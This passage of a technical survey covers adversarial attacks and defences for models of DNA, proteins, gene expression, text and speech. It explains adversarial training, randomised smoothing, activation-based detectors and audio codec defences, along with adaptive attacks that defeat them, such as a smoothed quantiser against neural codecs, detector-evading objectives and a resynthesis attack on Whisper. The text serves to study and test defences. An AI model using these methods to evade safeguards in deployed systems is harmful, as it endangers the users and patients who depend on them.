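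The ranking matches the one for English text, where direct substitutions also beat gradient attacks on the embeddings. However, the PGD figure averages over very different results. On HyenaDNA, one of the models, PGD's success rate ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the task.

The near-perfect scores of the substitution attacks may count some correct answers as mistakes. English has synonyms, but there is no general list of DNA fragments that can replace each other without consequences. Luo and colleagues warn that a single changed letter can have substantial biological effects, and report that the attacks often hit biologically important regions. If a substitution destroys a promoter, "not a promoter" is the correct answer. Determining whether the models were wrong would require laboratory tests of the altered sequences, or at least substitutions already known to be harmless.

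In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) studied models that predict whether a protein mutation causes disease. These models compare the probabilities of the normal and mutated proteins and treat a large difference as a sign of harm. They applied FGSM to the embeddings with ε at 0.01. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 on mutations linked to diseases of the heart muscle, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 on those linked to irregular heartbeat. An embedding shifted by 0.01 per coordinate is not the embedding of any amino acid, and rounding it to the nearest one would probably restore the original protein, although Zhan and Moore describe the attack as a subtle change to the sequence.

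Zhan and Moore also placed ten extra vectors in front of each protein and adjusted them to make harmless mutations look harmful to the model. These vectors resemble the short sounds that silence Whisper, but they correspond to no amino acids, whereas a loudspeaker can play the sounds. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for heart-muscle disease and from 0.83 to 0.79 for irregular heartbeat. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model's own weights also changed during the attack. If they did, the attack partly retrained the model to give wrong answers, which is not evasion.

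## Which defences carry over, and how they fail

Like most attacks, most defences against evasion need only a vector and a classifier, so they can run on speech, gene expression or text. But every defence rests on an assumption about which changes an attacker will make, and that assumption usually comes from work on images. A defence can therefore run on new data but protect against changes that no attacker would choose.

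Results for defences are also harder to interpret than results for attacks, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a defence that survives a test may only have faced a weak attack. The most informative test is an adaptive attack.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training process. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over the allowed changes $S$:

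$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the altered examples. In practice, the software attacks each batch of training examples with PGD and updates the weights on the results. It has to recompute the attacks after each update because a change that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. With ten PGD steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as standard training.

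A linear classifier needs no search. With labels of +1 and −1, the worst change within an $L_\infty$ budget lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so logistic regression minimises the average of

$$\log\big(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The microarray classifier of El Ghaoui and Natsoulis has the same structure, with a separate perturbation budget for each gene, so it was an early form of adversarial training.

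In the linear case, this protection also makes the classifier discard weakly informative genes. Suppose a gene averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other. An attacker whose budget exceeds μ can push the gene's average past the midpoint, so using the gene does more harm than good and training drives its weight to zero. A classifier can be about 99.8% accurate by adding up 20,000 independent genes whose class averages each lie only 0.02 standard deviations from the midpoint. Training it against a budget of that size would leave it no usable genes. The method can only work well if some features differ strongly between the classes.

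Sadria and colleagues tried adversarial training on a network that classified simulated cells of nine types with 98.2% accuracy. They attacked it with FGSM and PGD, then retrained it on the 2,700 original cells and the 2,700 altered ones. Accuracy on attacked cells rose from as low as 30% to almost 100%. Retraining also helped when they had removed 75% to 85% of the cells of three types, and it improved robustness on real data from the mouse hippocampus and pancreas.

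This procedure differs from the min-max formula because the cells were altered by attacking the original network. The researchers don't say in the paper's main text whether they then attacked the retrained network. If they reused attacks on the original, the high accuracy shows only that the new network could handle the kind of changes it was trained on. FGSM also uses a cell's correct type to calculate the change, so cells of the same type tend to move in the same direction. A retrained network could learn to recognise the type from the change itself, a problem that image researchers call label leaking.

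The large budget is another reason for doubt. With ε at 1.2 and every gene scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an attacker can close a gap of 2.4 between two cell types by lowering a gene by 1.2 in one and raising it by 1.2 in the other. If the nine types are equally common, the average level of a gene can differ between active and inactive types by at most 2.0 when the gene is active in four types, and by at most 3.2 when it is active in only one. To stay near 100% under a fresh attack, the network would have to rely on genes that are specific to one type and vary very little within it. Simulated data might contain such genes, but staying near 100% would still be remarkable.

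There is better evidence that adversarial training has the side benefit of making important genes easier to identify. The simulation had 65 genes that the researchers had designated as important. For most cell types, methods for explaining a network's decisions found more of these genes after adversarial training. Sadria and colleagues speculate that the training keeps gradients closer to the directions in which real data vary. A simpler explanation, suggested by the linear example, is that the training moves weight from many weak genes to a few strong ones.

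Decision trees need a different method. Sadria and colleagues had to replace the random forest in a published cell classifier with a support vector machine before they could attack it.

For text, Miyato and colleagues trained on altered word embeddings. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in a document. Their method adds

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

which is the best single step within an $L_2$ budget if the loss is roughly linear. A related version, virtual adversarial training, looks for the change that most alters the network's own prediction, so it can also learn from documents without labels.

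Miyato and colleagues didn't intend this as a defence, and it would cover the wrong changes. A small ball around a word's vector usually contains no other word, while a larger one may contain opposites as well as synonyms. A misspelling can move a word far outside the ball, and appending fifty pleasant words lengthens the document, which no change to its existing vectors can represent. A defender can instead make $S$ a list of permitted edits and search it during training. This matches what attackers do, but the defender has to think of the edits in advance.

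Even with a suitable $S$, adversarial training may fail on inputs that differ from the training data, because it only makes the network robust around the training examples, as Miller and colleagues point out in their survey. This is a particular concern for expression profiles, whose values depend on the laboratory, the technology and the other samples in the batch.

### Certificates from random noise

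Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every change within a given distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the answer can't change within an $L_2$ distance of

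$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the most common class, $p_B$ is that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because the noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the probability of the leading class can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.64 because a move of that size could lower the leading class from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise the runner-up from 0.1 to 0.5.

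The proof holds for any classifier, so smoothing also works on random forests. Smoothing requires many classifications, because the defender has to estimate $p_A$ from samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all produced the same answer, the radius would be only about 2.5σ at 99.9% confidence.

For audio, the guarantee is valid but covers only tiny changes, because the noise has to be weak enough for the recogniser to keep working. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, uniform noise with a standard deviation of about 0.012, on a scale where the loudest reading is 1, raised the word error rate (WER) of a small Whisper model only from 5.3% to 6.1%. If σ is 0.01 and the probabilities are the same as before, the radius is 0.0128. Spread evenly over the 160,000 readings in ten seconds of speech, this allows a change of 0.000032 per reading, or about one step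 on the 16-bit scale. In the same study, PGD with a limit of 0.001 per reading raised Whisper's WER to 38.5%. In a ten-second recording, such an attack can reach an $L_2$ size of 0.4, about 30 times the certified radius.

A smoothed recogniser might withstand much larger attacks in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. Speech also has no short list of classes to vote on. Noisy copies of one recording can produce many slightly different sentences, so there may be no complete sentence common enough to certify. Olivier and Raj adapted smoothing to speech in 2021 by cleaning up the noisy copies and combining their transcripts word by word. This makes voting practical, but the theorem is about how often a single complete output occurs, so it doesn't directly cover a sentence assembled from several transcripts.

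For gene expression, a radius of 0.64 on standardised data would protect against a change of 0.64 standard deviations in one gene, or 0.0045 in each of 20,000 genes. FGSM with ε at 1 moves one of the simulated 1,200-gene cells by a distance of 34.6, which is 54 times the radius. Dividing each gene's value by its measurement error before adding the noise makes the guarantee more meaningful, because the certificate then covers larger changes in noisy genes than in stable ones. But an attacker who edits the data file has no reason to stay within measurement error.

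For LSI, a certified radius of 0.64 may be too small to cover even one added word. In the example of a spam filter with four words, adding "meeting" once moves the document's vector by 0.71. More noise would increase the radius but make it harder to tell spam from ordinary mail.

Word embeddings need a different kind of certificate, and two groups developed one around 2020. Jia and colleagues list the permitted replacements for each word and draw a box around their vectors. They then calculate the highest and lowest scores any point in the box could produce. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted replacements can change the answer. This avoids testing every combination, which would be impossible for a 70-word review with five options per word. The box also contains points that match no word, so the method can fail to certify a safe text.

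Ye, Gong and Liu apply smoothing to the words themselves, repeatedly replacing them with random synonyms and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions. Suppose every word's list has ten synonyms, and an attacker's replacement word shares nine of them with the original. One replacement can then change the probability of any class by at most 0.1, and $k$ replacements can change it by at most $1-0.9^k$. If $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, no four replacements can change the answer. After five, $p_A$ could fall to 0.49 and $p_B$ could rise to 0.51.

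These certificates match the attack much better than a ball around a vector does, but their value depends on the quality of the synonym lists. If a list includes "bad" as a synonym for "good", the certificate guarantees that the classifier's output will stay the same even when that swap reverses the author's opinion. The lists also don't cover misspellings or extra sentences.

### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

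A detector tries to recognise an attacked input so that the system can reject it or ask a person to check. Miller and colleagues argue in *When Not to Classify* that this is often a better goal than classifying the input correctly, because if the attacker supplied the input, a correct classification benefits nobody except perhaps the attacker. This is convincing for a system that answers only the person who submits the input, but less so for a spam filter, because the recipient benefits when the filter correctly labels the spammer's message as spam.

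Their detector examines the activity inside a neural network. An earlier detector had looked for inputs whose internal activity was unusual for the predicted class. It failed badly against the optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner on small colour photographs, because 80% of the attacked images looked more typical than the originals. Miller and colleagues added a second clue. If an attacker has changed a dog slightly to make the network answer "cat", the internal activity may be unusual for a cat and also too typical of a dog. The basic procedure is as follows:

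1. Using clean training data, estimate how the activity in one layer is distributed for each class.
2. For a new input, note the class that the network predicts.
3. Find the other class under which the observed activity is most likely.
4. Compare the odds between these two classes according to the distributions with the odds according to the network, and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

Let $P$ be the pair of probabilities from the distributions and $Q$ the pair from the network. The detector measures their disagreement as

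$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05. If the distributions give 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.02. If they give 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.9, which is strong evidence that something is wrong.

The best version examines pairs of units in several layers and gives more weight to pairs of classes that the network rarely confuses. It caught 81% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the colour photographs with false alarms on 12% of clean images, or 96% with false alarms on 28%. The best earlier result was 81% with 28% false alarms. Even a 12% false alarm rate would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If ten of 10,000 inputs were attacks, the system would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 1,200 others.

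The calculation doesn't use pixels, so it could also run on a network that classifies sounds or expression profiles. Miller and colleagues tested it only on images, but they expect it to suit speech recognition, perhaps with a model that tracks how sounds follow one another. For text, they suggest probability tables. For gene expression, the main difficulty may be the amount of data. A single normal distribution over 100 units has 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate, whereas the simulated dataset of Sadria and colleagues averaged 300 cells per type. Looking at pairs of units makes each estimate easier. The calculation also needs internal layers to examine, which a decision tree doesn't have.

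Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi applied a check from image research to gene expression data. They joined all the profiles in an altered dataset into one long signal, used a Fourier transform to calculate how much of its variation was fast or slow, and compared this spectrum with that of the unaltered dataset. A similarity of 1 means the two spectra match perfectly. For the tumour data, their main attack scored about 0.9 and random changes scored 0.004 or 0.005. They conclude that the main attack is hard to detect.

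This is a weak test of whether a laboratory would notice an attack. Genes have no natural order, so sorting them differently would change the spectrum, whereas frequencies in a photograph reflect edges and textures. The comparison also requires the original data, which a laboratory receiving an altered file would not have. It combines thousands of profiles, so a change to one patient's record would hardly affect the result. The scores were often much lower for samples that the attack had turned into false negatives, so the attack was less well hidden where a missed diagnosis could do the most harm. These scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.71 for the tumour data and fell to 0.10 for one classifier of the COVID-19 data.

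Speech allows a more natural check because it unfolds over time. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues proposed transcribing just the first part of a recording and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two usually agree for ordinary speech, but an adversarial change optimised for the complete recording may not work when the recogniser gets only half of it.

But this check suits only one kind of attack. A short sound that silences Whisper comes at the start of the recording, so the transcripts of the first half and the whole recording would both be empty, and the check would miss the attack. Transcribing the recording again without its first second would expose the attack, unless the attacker had placed the sound somewhere else.

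### Whether stronger attacks are easier to detect

Miller and colleagues claim in their survey that larger changes are easier to detect, and experiments on images partly support this. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector's AUC was only 0.71 at the lowest strength, where 31% of attempts fooled the classifier, and rose as the attack got stronger. Detection also improved when an attack could alter more pixels of a handwritten digit. For FGSM, however, Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, perhaps because a larger step did little to increase the attack's real strength.

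The claim holds for changes that push an input away from ordinary data, but not for changes that bring it closer to ordinary data of another class. For example, a detector that looks for unusual profiles would find little unusual in the altered tissue profiles of Targonski and colleagues, although those attacks were far stronger than a small FGSM shift.

An attacker can also aim at the detector. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for detection to the attacker's objective:

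$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2 + c\,\big(f(x+\delta) + D(x+\delta)\big)$$

The term $f$ is positive while the classifier is still correct, and $D$ is positive while the detector raises an alarm. With the detector set to a 14% false alarm rate, at most about 25% of attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The success rate again peaked at an intermediate strength.

This is a fairly good result for the defence, but another attack might do better. The search changed one pixel value at a time in steps of 0.05 and kept a change only if it lowered the total, so it could easily get stuck. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success. If attempts were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed 94% of the time.

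Some researchers say that every defence should withstand an attacker who knows all about it. In their survey, Miller and colleagues object that only an insider would know the details of a secret detector, and that attackers have no natural way to query it. They add that a system shouldn't answer "don't know" when it detects an attack, because this would let the attacker test inputs against the detector. But they also recommend blocking an attacker's access after detection, which would reveal much the same information. Secrecy may help a hospital that built its own detector, but experiments with audio compression show that it can't protect a defence based on public software.

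### Compressing the input

Another approach is to clean every input before classifying it. The survey by Miller and colleagues covers several ways to do this, such as setting random features to zero, blurring, and rounding values to a coarse scale. They note that setting features to zero has no effect on the many values that are already zero, a problem that also applies to sequencing data. For features that are either 0 or 1, they suggest recoding the values as −1 and 1.

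Rounding can make an attack stronger. Suppose a laboratory records a gene as "on" above 7.2 and "off" otherwise. A change from 6.5 to 6.7 disappears, but a change from 7.1 to 7.3 switches the record from "off" to "on".

Neural audio codecs are a more complex form of rounding. An encoder network turns sound into a sequence of vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder network turns the result back into sound. The codecs in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* use several codebooks in turn. The first gives a rough approximation and each later one approximates the remaining error, so using fewer codebooks discards more detail.

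Suppose the codebooks contain single numbers instead of vectors, with 0.5 and 1 in the first and −0.2, 0 and 0.2 in the second. The quantiser approximates both 0.70 and 0.73 as 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, but it approximates 0.76 as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A small change in the input therefore either disappears, as from 0.70 to 0.73, or becomes larger, as from 0.73 to 0.76.

The experiments used the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech recordings. An initial comparison showed that the attack did more than add noise. With changes of up to 0.01 per reading, random noise left Whisper's WER at 5.6%, while PGD raised it to 82.1%. For wav2vec 2.0, the figures were 4.4% and 23.2%.

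The next test compressed recordings that PGD had altered by up to 0.001 per reading. The attack did not account for the compression. MP3 ran at 8 kilobits per second and the other codecs at about 4.5.

| Compression before recognition | Whisper, WER | wav2vec 2.0, WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
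| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the attack's damage. They often worked best with an intermediate number of codebooks, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attack. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone had caused.

An attacker who knows about the codec can't get a useful gradient through it directly, because the quantiser's slope is zero almost everywhere. A common workaround is to run the real codec forwards and calculate the gradient as if the codec had returned its input unchanged. The researchers also averaged the loss over eight slightly noisy copies. Even with changes of up to 0.01, this adaptive attack raised Whisper's WER to only 8.7% to 11.2% with the neural codecs, so the codecs looked like an excellent defence.

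However, the adaptive attack evidently failed to find effective changes that existed. With a budget of 0.005, it produced a WER of about 7% with each of the three neural codecs, whereas plain PGD had produced 8.9% to 11.1% with a fifth of the budget and no knowledge of the codec. The tests used different numbers of recordings, but an attacker with more information and a larger budget should never do worse.

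The researchers confirmed this by tracking the attack's loss, which had barely moved. They then designed an attack that replaces the quantiser with a smooth version while it searches. Instead of the nearest codebook entry, the smooth version uses an average of all the entries $e_j$, with weights that fall with their distance from the vector $r$:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(-\|r-e_i\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

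With entries of 0.5 and 1 and τ at 0.1, the first codebook's output rises smoothly from 0.725 to 0.762 as the input rises from 0.73 to 0.76, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The program gradually lowers τ so that this output, an average of the entries, approaches the nearest entry. The final test uses the real codec.

With a budget of 0.005, the smooth attack generally caused more errors than plain PGD or the earlier adaptive attack, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. The advantage of using an intermediate number of codebooks largely disappeared. A company that chose its settings using plain PGD would have optimised for an attacker who didn't know about the codec, even though anyone can download EnCodec. The smooth attack isn't the strongest possible either, since the researchers used the same schedule for τ with every codec instead of tuning it for each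 one.

On any kind of data, a defence can remove the gradient without removing the weakness. Rounding expression values, ranking genes and correcting spelling may all do this. An attacker can still use a smooth approximation of the defence, or build the attack on a substitute model and transfer it. Before trusting such a defence, a tester should check that a larger perturbation budget does more damage and that an adaptive attack does at least as well as a transferred one.

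### Changes outside the defended set

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* uses a network called WavLM to turn speech into features that describe its sounds, alters those features slightly, and uses a vocoder, a network that generates sound, to turn them back into speech. If $E$ is the first network and $V$ is the vocoder, the altered recording is

$$x' = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le 0.1$$

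so the change can be up to a tenth of the features' overall size. The program follows the gradient through the vocoder and a Whisper model for 50 steps, with a penalty for jerky or shrill sound. It takes about ten seconds per recording.

The researchers developed all their attacks on undefended Whisper small and then tried them on defended versions. The table shows some of the word error rates (WERs) on English speech. Muting Whisper is Raina and colleagues' short sound meant to stop Whisper from transcribing, and VMI-FGSM is a variant of FGSM designed to transfer better. The defences WaveGuard and AudioPure process the audio before recognition.

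| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

Adversarial training seems to defeat PGD almost completely but hardly affects the feature attack. Three other forms of adversarial training gave similar results, as did tests on Mandarin speech. When the researchers left out the part of the objective that attacks Whisper, the WER was only 6.6%, so the vocoder wasn't causing the errors. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech had a WER of 5.5%, which shows that the correct transcript hadn't changed.

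The 8.7% for PGD overstates the protection, because nobody attacked the adversarially trained model directly. VMI-FGSM, which also adds noise to the waveform, still reached 30.3% by transfer. A PGD attack run directly on the defended model could do more damage than either of these transferred attacks. The feature attack's 71.3% is more impressive because it was also achieved without access to the defended model.

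A defence against small waveform changes can miss this attack because even large changes can be hard to hear. For example, delaying a pure tone of 1,000 hertz by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. This changes the waveform by up to twice the tone's amplitude, but a listener hears the same tone. A vocoder can shift the waves in speech in similar ways, so its output can sound almost identical to the original while lying far outside the budget used in training. Adversarial training covers only the set $S$ in its formula, and this $S$ contains quiet noise but not resynthesised speech.

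A defender could add resynthesised speech to the training set, but an attacker could then try a different encoder or vocoder. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues about perfect distance measures suggests that no simple perturbation budget will include every harmless change.

Protecting a classifier against one set of changes can also make it more vulnerable to another. Suppose one gene averages +2 in tumours and −2 in healthy tissue, and 99 other genes average +0.1 and −0.1. A classifier that uses only the strong gene gives an average tumour a score of 2, while one that adds up all 100 genes gives it 11.9. An attacker who shifts every gene equally needs a shift of 2 to defeat the first classifier but only 0.119 to defeat the second. An attacker who changes a single gene needs a change of 2 for the first and 11.9 for the second.

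Adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget favours the first classifier. The survey by Miller and colleagues describes a defence that favours the second. It is a support vector machine that has to spread its weight over many features, so that the others still count when an attacker corrupts a few. A laboratory choosing between these defences has to know whether its attacker is more likely to alter the whole file slightly or a few genes a lot.
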